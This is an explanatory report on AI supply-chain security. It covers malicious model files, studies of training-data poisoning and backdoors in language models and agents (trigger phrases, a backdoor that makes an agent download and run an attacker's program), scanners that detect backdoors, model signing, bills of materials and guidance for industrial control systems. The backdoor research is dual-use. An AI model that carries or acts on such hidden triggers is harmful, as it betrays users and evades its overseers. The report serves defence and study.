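Scanning takes little effort and catches known malware before many people download it. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the site scans every file whenever a repository changes, but KIberblick reported in November that the company's documentation limits this to files under 2 GB, and many language models are larger. A separate scan lists the functions that a pickle file would import, though Hugging Face warns that this is not foolproof. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes an earlier case in which the site's scanners failed to flag two malicious pickle models.

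Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious, and JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says that JFrog's scanner and Hugging Face's can disagree about the same model. A developer who sees several harmless models flagged may ignore the next warning. A clean result is also weak evidence of safety, particularly for a new file from an unknown account.

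A weights-only format removes the risk of hidden instructions in the weights file, without anyone having to recognise a particular attack. Vendors that have the choice should use one by default. Older models still have to be converted, which means opening the original pickle file, preferably on a machine that holds nothing valuable. Adoption can be slow. Nguyen and colleagues found that only four of 24 models derived from one popular flagged model had moved to safetensors. The format also does not protect against malicious templates, wrappers or separate program files.

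Isolated loading means opening a model on a machine, or in a sealed-off part of one, that has no passwords and little network access. If someone had loaded the agent's fake Llama model this way, its program could have stolen little. Restricting the network to approved addresses would not have been enough, because the program sent stolen data to Hugging Face, and a machine needs access to that site to download models from it. ThreatRoundup therefore recommends letting such machines download from the site but not upload to it. Isolation does not protect against harmful errors in a model's output, such as a drafted medical report that omits a bleed.

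The vendor can also keep an internal registry, a private store of approved models from which all its developers must download. A reviewer reads the template and any code once, records the exact version and its hash, and blocks later changes until they have been reviewed. This would have kept out Mir2k's change of 26 November. But a company that approved the file on 24 November would have stored the hidden Windows program along with the harmless template, and the hash would still have matched.

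A registry's safety therefore depends on how well models are reviewed, and a mistake in review affects every team that uses the registry. For a GGUF model, the vendor can reduce the risk by converting the original developer's weights itself and supplying a template that its own staff have read. It must also keep monitoring the source after approving a model, because copies in private registries keep working after Hugging Face disables a malicious model. The vendor then has to find those copies and the products that contain them.

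## Training data: how few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker can also poison the text or images a model learns from instead of tampering with the finished model. The attack then leaves no trace in the model file except in the weights.

Most research on data poisoning at this scale concerns language models, which are first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it copied from public websites. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues argued that outsiders could tamper with such collections in practice. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the pages, so an attacker who buys one of those addresses can change what later users download. Others copy Wikipedia, and the group estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of its text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational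 Propaganda* (2026) that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in one modern dataset.

It was still unclear how much text an attacker would have to alter. Experiments on pretraining had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model this is a huge amount of text, so the attack seemed less practical as models grew.

### The 250-document experiment

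In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that this assumption was wrong for a simple backdoor. The researchers were mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They used about 20 tokens, or short pieces of text, per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text.

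Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a made-up keyword. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the keyword appeared, then produce nonsense. Anthropic says the researchers chose this harmless effect partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training.

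To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the keyword, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeably worse writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the keyword raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the models wrote normally without it.

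One hundred poisoned documents were too few to backdoor a model of any size tested. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor took hold after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The attacker's share of each training set is that total divided by the size of the set. The last column shows how many such documents the attacker would have needed to control 0.1 per cent of each set.

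| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The poisoned share of the training data was almost 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, but the attack worked about equally well on both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. If so, adding more web text does not make a developer safer, and it gives attackers more places to plant poisoned documents.

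The researchers found similar results in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the vendor of the head-scan tool does. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work more than 80 per cent of the time. In another test they fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data.

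All of these were language models. For medical AI more broadly, Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies, some of them on medical images, and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough whatever the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues' experiment supports this for text, but doesn't show that the number stays constant for models that analyze scans.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

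Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic cautions that more complex ones, such as bypassing a model's safety rules, have proved harder to implant. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before they release it, and this further training might remove a backdoor.

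In an appendix, Souly and colleagues tested this on their German-switching models by training them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent. For Pythia, an open model they had poisoned during pretraining, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. The test was favourable because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. A developer who does not know what the attacker planted can only train against harmful behaviour in general.

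Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran a more realistic test and got a more worrying result. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned, then used three stages of clean training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5 per cent.

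These attacks used far more than 250 documents. The lowest dose Hu and colleagues tried was 2,500 documents. That was one two-hundredth of the main dose, so the main dose must have been about 500,000. At the lowest dose, with the rare string as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of requests, though this result comes from a single training run. So a dangerous backdoor can survive clean training, but nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant one that does.

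Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They poisoned pretraining text so that models would favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned the models on clean examples. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. One possible reason is that their poison had no trigger. Clean training can weaken a bias that affects ordinary answers, but it may not change how a model responds to a trigger that is absent from the clean examples.

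### Medical misinformation

Poisoned training data can do harm without a trigger if it changes what a model says about medicine. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes an experiment that Alber and colleagues published in Nature Medicine. They added false medical information to the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. According to NYU Langone Health, the hospital system where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Common medical benchmarks, which are standard test sets, did not detect the poisoned models.

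One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Such a document reads like any other medical text, so it is harder to filter out than gibberish. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

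The two experiments measure the amount of poisoned data differently. Alber and colleagues' main figure is a share of the training data, so it doesn't show whether a fixed number of false articles would mislead a much larger model. True claims on the same subject also counteract false ones, whereas a made-up keyword appears only in the poisoned documents. An attacker would therefore probably have the most success with a topic that little has been written about.

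The team also built a check that compares medical claims in the models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone Health reports that the check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content in a simulation. AMPLYFI's *Data poisoning*, a company blog post about the study, gives an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. F1 combines sensitivity, the share of harmful passages that the check catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The two figures imply a precision of about 80 per cent, so for every 1,000 harmful passages, the check would miss 81 and raise about 225 false alarms.

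In a hospital, a larger share of the alarms would probably be false, because harmful passages should be much rarer in daily use than in a test designed to produce them. The check also depends on a complete and correct database. It cannot help a radiologist whose tool has missed a bleed, because the database contains nothing about that patient's scan.

### Routes into the data

Writing 250 poisoned documents is easy. Anthropic argues that the hard part for an attacker is getting them into the training set, and that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

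Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on someone else's website would end up in training data. They inserted text into stored copies of web pages, without posting anything online, and ran the pages through the tools that developers use to prepare data. About 3.4 per cent of pages had a comment section, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering. Multiplied together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. They also ruled out online advertisements, because the text of advertisements does not end up in the extracted pages.

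A medical vendor that trains only on scans from partner hospitals is not exposed to web comments, although the base model it starts from may be. To poison the vendor's own data, an attacker would need access to a hospital, a labelling contractor or the vendor itself. Abtahi and colleagues note that radiology technicians, records staff and data analysts have such access through their jobs. An attacker targeting a factory's fault detector would need to reach the sensors, the database of past readings or the people who label the faults. This makes the attack harder for a stranger, but an insider needs no hacking skills and may have months to add a few examples at a time.

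Privacy protections can hide the source of poisoned data. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and shares only the changes to the weights, so the other hospitals cannot inspect the data behind a suspicious change. Abtahi and colleagues also imagine people visiting clinics with invented symptoms so that AI tools writing up the consultations add false records to future training data. They know of no precedent and give the scenario a low confidence rating.

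Poisoning training data is slow. An attacker can act faster against an AI tool that looks up documents while it answers, by hiding instructions in a web page or clinical note that the tool will read. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this risk as often more pressing than data poisoning for such tools.

### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Experiments confirm that ordinary performance tests miss backdoors because they lack the trigger. Souly and colleagues ran one poisoned Pythia model through eight standard tests, and its scores stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model.

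Guessing the trigger is impractical without some clue. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a tester trying a million a second would need about four years to test them all. The tester would also have to know the trigger's length and what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers using evidence from the model itself. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and the researchers found a way to make the models repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tests suspicious phrases. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need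 the exact wording.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models to test, a scanner that wrongly flags one in ten would still raise no false alarms about a quarter of the time.

The scanner needs the model's weights, so a hospital cannot use it on a model it reaches only through a cloud service. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and that the team tested it only on language models. The scanner therefore offers no assurance about the head-scan tool, where the trigger might be a faint mark on an image and the output a slightly lower score.

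*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which finds phrases related to a trigger. For a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" between two vertical bars, it found phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator search for the trigger. Researchers have also trained detectors that monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. These worked very well on models the researchers had backdoored themselves.

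### Protecting the data

Familiar security measures do little against poisoning. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Sherman (2025) divides the data side of the supply chain into seven components: training data, testing data, models, their architectures, their weights, and two kinds of tools that connect them to other software. Sherman argues that policymakers tend to focus on one component at a time, and that existing standards for access control, monitoring and encryption already cover many of the risks, such as theft and leaks. Poisoned training data and backdoors are the exceptions. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or changing a hospital's scans, but it doesn't stop a technician with authorized access from adding a false label.

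Sherman recommends that organisations "Know Your Supplier", which includes checking that everyone who provides data, models or tools has suitable safeguards. For training data, the most direct safeguard is to choose sources carefully. A vendor can accept scans only from hospitals that record who added each one, and prefer a base model whose developer discloses its sources. Being selective makes the training data less varied, so a tool trained on scans from three well-run hospitals may work badly at a fourth with different scanners or patients.

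Quarantine means keeping new data where the training software can't access it until someone has checked it. A second radiologist can relabel a sample without seeing the original labels, and staff can compare each batch with earlier ones from the same hospital. Waiting also allows time for later evidence, such as a follow-up scan that confirms a bleed. But random checks alone can easily miss poisoned images. If 250 images in a million are poisoned, a reviewer who looks at 1,000 has only a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and might not recognise it.

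Filters can examine every item, but they have to be extremely accurate. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents, a filter that catches 97 per cent of them still lets through 300, more than Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues report that their most effective poison read like ordinary technical writing, so filters had little to recognise. They consider it more practical to control what an agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands. Such controls would not help with the head-scan tool, which issues no commands.

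A vendor can also train several models on different parts of the data and compare their answers. Suppose five hospitals supply scans and the vendor trains five models, each leaving out a different hospital's data. If the poison came from a single hospital, four models would have the backdoor and one would not. All five would probably agree on ordinary test scans, which don't contain the trigger. The comparison becomes useful when the vendor runs all five models on real patients' scans, where an attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor. The clean model's different answer can then alert a radiologist.

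Training and running five models costs more, but it is realistic for a small scan reader, though not for a large language model. The method fails if all five start from the same poisoned base model. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the current model with its older versions and with other vendors' products, which could also expose a compromised supplier, but they have not tested the idea or worked out its cost. Models also disagree for reasons other than poisoning, such as an unusual scanner, so someone has to investigate each pattern of disagreement. If the cause is poisoning, the vendor must find every model trained on the bad scans, which it can do only if it recorded where each scan came from and which models used it.

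## Proof of origin: the eight-country guidance on AI supply chains

The AI supply chain guidance from eight countries' cybersecurity agencies recommends keeping such records. The Australian Cyber Security Centre led the work and first published the guidance in October 2025, according to TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US also signed the March 2026 update. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new advice on reassessing risks when adopting AI, quarantining and testing outside data, and testing whether models behave as expected.

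The guidance is voluntary and is meant for organisations that develop or buy AI systems. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the full text as published by New Zealand's NCSC, leaves each organisation to set priorities according to its own risks. Buyers can turn the advice into questions for their vendors.

| Part of the supply chain | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Data | Use reputable sources, test outside data on an isolated system, track changes, and remove sensitive details the model does not need |
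| Models | Prefer file formats that cannot run code, choose models with documented training data, test them regularly, and keep a registry of approved versions |
| Software | Check signatures, scan for malware, keep an inventory of components, and give each program only the permissions it needs |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Require signed drivers and firmware, check the start-up software for tampering, and manage the equipment over a separate network |
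| Third-party services | Review the supplier's security, and use the contract to secure audit rights, limit the use of data and divide responsibilities |

Much of this is ordinary security practice, and the guidance refers technical staff to other documents for details. Much of the AI-specific advice is about where data and models came from and whether anyone has changed them.

### The 2025 guidance on data

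Four of the eight countries had already published more detailed advice on data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The document recommends that developers sign each original dataset, and that anyone who changes the data sign the new version. A database should keep all old entries so that nobody can secretly rewrite the history. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and stop the run if the check fails.

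The NSA and its partners also explain how hashes protect datasets that consist of web addresses. An attacker can poison such a dataset by buying expired addresses, which costs about $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for one. If the dataset's curator publishes a hash of each item, users can discard anything that no longer matches. Hashes don't work for text that a developer collects straight from the web, because there is no reviewed original to compare it with. The guidance advises organisations that cannot check such data themselves not to use it for now.

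The guidance also proposes adding clean training data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' experiment, published later in 2025, suggests that this would do little against a backdoor with a secret trigger, although it may still help against false claims.

The March 2026 guidance extends the approach from data to models, software, hardware and services. It also tells organisations to require and maintain inventories of their software and AI components.

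### Hashes and signatures

In a hypothetical example, a developer publishes an open language model. A specialist firm fine-tunes it on pump manuals and old alarm logs, then compresses it to run on a small server. A water utility uses this modified model to summarise alarms for its control room. If the model leaves out a warning about chlorine levels, the operators may not notice unsafe water in time.

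The developer publishes a hash of the model, and the firm calculates the hash of the file it downloaded. If the two match, the files are identical, because even a tiny change would produce a different hash. But an attacker who can replace the model on the developer's website can probably replace the hash too. The eight-country guidance also warns that a checksum or hash verifies a dataset only against its published source, and cannot reveal changes made before publication.

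A digital signature solves the problem of the replaced hash. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and the firm checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key cannot make a valid signature for a different file. The firm still has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign the replacement file with a different key. A file with a valid signature can still be malicious, as LiteLLM's signed release showed.

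Because a model usually consists of several files, a signature on the weights alone leaves the others unprotected. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers them all, from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing program calculates a hash for every file, including the settings and tokenizer, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. If someone changes a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if someone changes the manifest, the signature fails. Arif and colleagues report that publishers of open models rarely sign the whole folder, because they treat templates and settings as code that others will edit.

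OMS works with several kinds of keys. One option is Sigstore, a free signing service. As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains, Sigstore ties short-lived keys to people's existing identities and records the signatures in a public log. Developers can search the log for signatures they did not make.

The tools are still fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing program in April 2025, and the OMS specification followed in June. The chipmaker NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the format, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). But the program's October 2025 release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, 2025), was still labelled "alpha", meaning an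 early test version.

### Attestations and repeatable builds

The developer's signature no longer matches once the firm has changed the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each round of fine-tuning or compression requires new hashes and a new signature, which is slow for models of a terabyte or more. The utility therefore receives a file signed by the firm, but that signature does not link the file to the developer's model, so a dishonest firm could have started from a different one.

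A build attestation, a signed statement about how someone made a file, can provide the link because it contains the file's hash. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for such statements. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA attestation records which service built the file, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the components that went in. The utility can then check that the starting model's hash matches the one the developer published.

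SLSA's build levels describe how hard an attestation is to forge. At level 1, a record of the build exists, but nobody has to sign it. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates each build from the others and prevents customers' build instructions from accessing its signing key.

If an intruder at the firm replaces the finished model just before the firm signs it, the hash and signature will both be valid, but the attestation will not match, because it contains the hash of the model the build service produced. At level 1 the intruder might write a new attestation, but at level 3 they would have to break into the build service to do that. If the intruder changes the training data or instructions instead, an accurate attestation will include the change, but someone has to compare the attestation with what the firm meant to use. Such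 a comparison might have exposed LiteLLM's October release, because the pipeline had fetched its code from a lookalike repository.

Anyone who relies on an attestation still has to trust the build service, unless the build is reproducible. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that over 96 per cent of the packages in one edition of Debian, a Linux operating system, are now reproducible. The eight-country guidance recommends reproducible builds for models too, but this is unrealistic at present for training, because it does not repeat exactly.

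Compression is easier to repeat than training, but publishers rarely provide enough information to repeat it. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a usable model. For 148 of these, the original weights and any calibration data were available. None of the 198 recorded the full computing environment used for the conversion, including the compiler settings. GGUF has no field for this information, so the omission is due to the format as well as publishers' habits.

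The researchers then tried to recreate files from four of the repositories. They could not reproduce any files of the most common compressed type using only the information on the publishers' pages. When they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for compressing each part of the model, seven of eight files matched exactly, so better records would solve much of the problem. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

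An exact match matters because ordinary differences between machines can hide tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, changes to up to 0.2 per cent of the weights could pass as ordinary differences, and their statistical check missed a carefully targeted change altogether. If the firm recorded its settings, an independent laboratory could repeat the compression and look for an exact match. That would reveal tampering during compression but not during fine-tuning, because honestly compressing a poisoned model also produces a repeatable result.

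### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what a product contains. On its own, it proves nothing about the components, since its author can make mistakes or lie. It becomes useful when someone discovers that a component is dangerous, because the utility can then check whether it has that component. *Agentic process evidence* points out that the list does not record who made a change or whether anyone reviewed it.

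According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued in 2023 that software inventories should include AI models and their data. The two main inventory formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for both. In a personal proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that both formats list the earlier models a model was built from without any cryptographic check. A firm could therefore name the wrong starting model and still produce a valid inventory. Sharif proposes a chain of signed attestations from the training data to each output.

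CISA issued a draft list of minimum contents for software inventories in August 2025. The final version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), appeared on 29 July 2026 with the support of 17 partner organisations. It replaces a US list from 2021. The new list includes a hash for each component and the inventory author's signature. It also covers the dependencies of dependencies, whereas the old minimum covered only top-level dependencies. CISA applies the list to AI software but adds no fields specific to AI.

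The G7 countries have written a separate list for AI. They published *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* in June 2025, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed with a detailed list of minimum elements on 12 May 2026. The list has seven groups of entries, covering the inventory itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. For the water utility, the most useful entries would be the model's hash and ancestry, and the source, labelling and hash of each dataset. The list is voluntary, and the French cybersecurity agency expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

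The G7 group considered including how much an AI system can decide without a person, which would help a buyer judge how much damage a compromised component could do. It left this out, partly because countries may cover autonomy in other rules. The lists also do not fully cover the smaller files in a model's folder. The G7 entry for a model's hash can refer to the weights alone, and CISA allows authors to omit files that are not code. An inventory could therefore follow both lists without giving a hash for a separate chat template.

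The table applies the four checks to three attacks on the water utility's model.

| Check | Someone swaps the file on the firm's download site | An intruder replaces the model before the firm signs it | Someone plants false alarm logs in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Catches it if the utility got the hash by another route | Misses it | Catches it only if the firm had already hashed the clean data |
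| Signature | Catches it if the utility checks for the firm's signature | Misses it | Catches it only if the firm had already signed the clean data |
| Build attestation | Catches it | Catches it unless the intruder can forge the attestation | Misses it, but identifies the dataset |
| Bill of materials | Catches it if the inventory is signed and includes the file's hash | Misses it | Misses it, but helps to find affected models later |

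Poisoned data is the hardest case because the attacker may act before anyone has made a record. If a contractor gives the firm false logs from the start, the firm will hash and sign them, and every later integrity check will pass. The firm can find the false logs only by examining the data or the model's behaviour. Once it finds them, the attestations and inventories should show which customers received a model trained on them.

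The utility could not make most of these checks if it used a model through a cloud service, because it would never have the file. Sharif states that no production system signs individual outputs to tie them to a particular model version. If the provider replaced the model, the utility would have to rely on its contract to learn of the change.

### How many models have signatures and documentation

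Few publishers on Hugging Face appear to sign their work. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million commits, or saved changes, to model repositories there in 2023. Only 1,240, or about 0.1 per cent, had a signature, and Hugging Face accepted 296 of those as valid. By comparison, *Claimed or Attested* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 per cent of 5.87 billion commits to public software projects. The Hugging Face figure predates OMS, so it does not show how many publishers have since adopted that format.

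Making signing compulsory can quickly raise the share of files that are signed. On Maven Central, a repository of Java packages that requires signatures, 97.1 per cent of the files from 2023 were signed. But about a quarter of those signatures failed verification, mostly because the public key had expired, was missing or had some other fault. Compulsory signing therefore also needs reliable key management and customers who check the signatures.

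Documentation is more common than signing, but it has large gaps. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an open-source program to generate inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Only 39 per cent of the inventories named a dataset, about 10 per cent included a safety assessment, and 211 inventories had a meaningful description of the model.

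Some of these gaps may come from the program. It left the intended-use field empty in every inventory, although at least one publisher had probably described an intended use. The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, not whether its content is true. Many of the 269 highest-scoring models were in GGUF format, and Liu and Tsai found no GGUF models with enough recorded information to repeat the conversion. Even a model with one of the highest scores on the site can therefore be impossible to verify from its documentation.

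Critics object that inventories are too incomplete to rely on and that nobody reads them. CISA responds to the first complaint by saying that authors must state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld, and that buyers may treat an inventory as incomplete if its author withholds essential details. Buyers can put such conditions in their contracts. Regardless of contracts, US law requires inventories for many medical devices, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires them for products with digital elements.

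CISA expects software to do most of the reading of these inventories. A program can compare thousands of listed components with public warnings about security flaws and alert staff to any match. This works well for ordinary packages, where a name and version number are often enough to identify the problem. It works less well for a poisoned dataset, which will not trigger an alert until someone discovers the poisoning and publishes the dataset's name or hash. The G7 group cautions that an inventory is "not sufficient" without tools that use it. The water utility would also need someone to act on the alert, and operators who can handle the alarms without the model until the firm replaces it.

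## Industrial control systems: the 2025 principles for using AI

A control room like the water utility's depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published on 3 December, gives joint government advice on adding AI to OT. Its title page lists nine agencies: three from the US and one each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The oil company BP and several security vendors also contributed.

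The four principles advise operators of critical infrastructure to understand the risks of AI, decide whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. A failsafe puts a system into a safe state, or returns it to conventional or manual control, when something fails. The document focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents because adding these to OT raises more complex safety and security questions than adding traditional statistical models or fixed control rules.

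### The Purdue model

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts the plant's devices and networks into levels by how directly they deal with the physical process. The table applies the model to an invented gas-fired power station.

| Level | In the power station | AI uses in the principles |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Valves, and vibration and temperature sensors on the generator | Supplying data to train models or reveal unusual readings |
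| 1: local controllers | Small computers that adjust the fuel supply or stop the generator | Small ready-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens for one generating unit | Models that warn operators of early signs of trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past readings from the whole station | Predicting maintenance needs and supporting operators' decisions |
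| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers for planning, purchasing and email | Language models and agents for business tasks, and analysis of exported plant data |

Predictive models, such as those that estimate the chance of a fault from sensor readings, mostly belong at levels 0 to 3, and language models in the offices at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners warn that a language model can invent a plausible but false answer. In one of the document's firmest statements, they conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

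What counts as a safety decision is less clear. The water utility's model only summarises alarms, but if it omits one, the operators may not know they have a decision to make. Diana Kelley, a security executive, gives a similar example in CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*. Even without an attack, a generative model at a water plant could misread unusual sensor values and make a recommendation that leads to the wrong dose of a chemical.

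Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that early adopters are also moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, where its output changes what equipment does. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial plants.

### A generator with a predictive-maintenance model

The principles include a fictional plan for a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The organisation in the plan hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The only risk the plan lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed fault could be worse, because the generator might break down without warning and injure someone nearby.

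If the power station buys such a model, its first protection is the contract. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and Kelley writes in CyberScoop that vendors are quietly adding AI features to other software. CISA and its partners advise operators to make vendors disclose these features, provide an SBOM, and explain where they host the models and how they use the plant's data. Vendors should also report any sign that the AI can give bad advice. The station needs such reports because it can't see the faults that other customers find.

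The contract should also let the operator switch AI features off, and the station should ask whether the product works without a permanent link to the vendor's cloud. The right to switch a feature off is of little use if the device cannot run without it, so staff should test the device with the feature off before they depend on the product.

The station then has to connect the model to its data. In a push-based architecture, a computer inside the plant sends selected readings to the AI system, which has no lasting permission to connect back. For example, the historian could send hourly vibration and temperature summaries to an intermediate server, where the model collects them. Malware like LiteLLM's on the model's server could steal those summaries but would have no standing route to the generator's controllers.

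The readings may be valuable to an attacker. Lee reports that a hacking group called KAMACITE spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure, and that such groups steal configuration files and alarm data. CISA and its partners add that a model trained on process data may retain some of it. The station should therefore send only the data the model needs.

After the plant pushes data out, the predictions still have to get back to the people who run the generator. CISA and its partners would ideally show the model's performance on existing control-room screens, but those are inside the plant's network. A plant computer could fetch each result and accept only a number within an expected range, or an engineer could read the prediction in the office and write a work order. Either method keeps the model's server from opening a connection into the plant, but a wrong prediction can still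 get through.

Before the model goes live, the station should test it on equipment that does not run the plant. It can start with a simple simulation and virtual controllers, then connect real controllers to a simulated generator. It should continue testing in the live plant only after that. The tests need to cover the model's predictions, its speed and its compatibility with older equipment. Replaying readings from past failures is useful, but like other performance tests it could miss a backdoor. Lee warns that pressure from boards, executives and investors is reducing the time for testing.

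The station also has to decide in advance when to stop relying on the model. CISA and its partners recommend thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, but let each operator choose the values. The station might set the threshold at a day without valid predictions, or more than a certain number of false alarms in a month. If the threshold were crossed, staff would go back to servicing the generator at fixed intervals.

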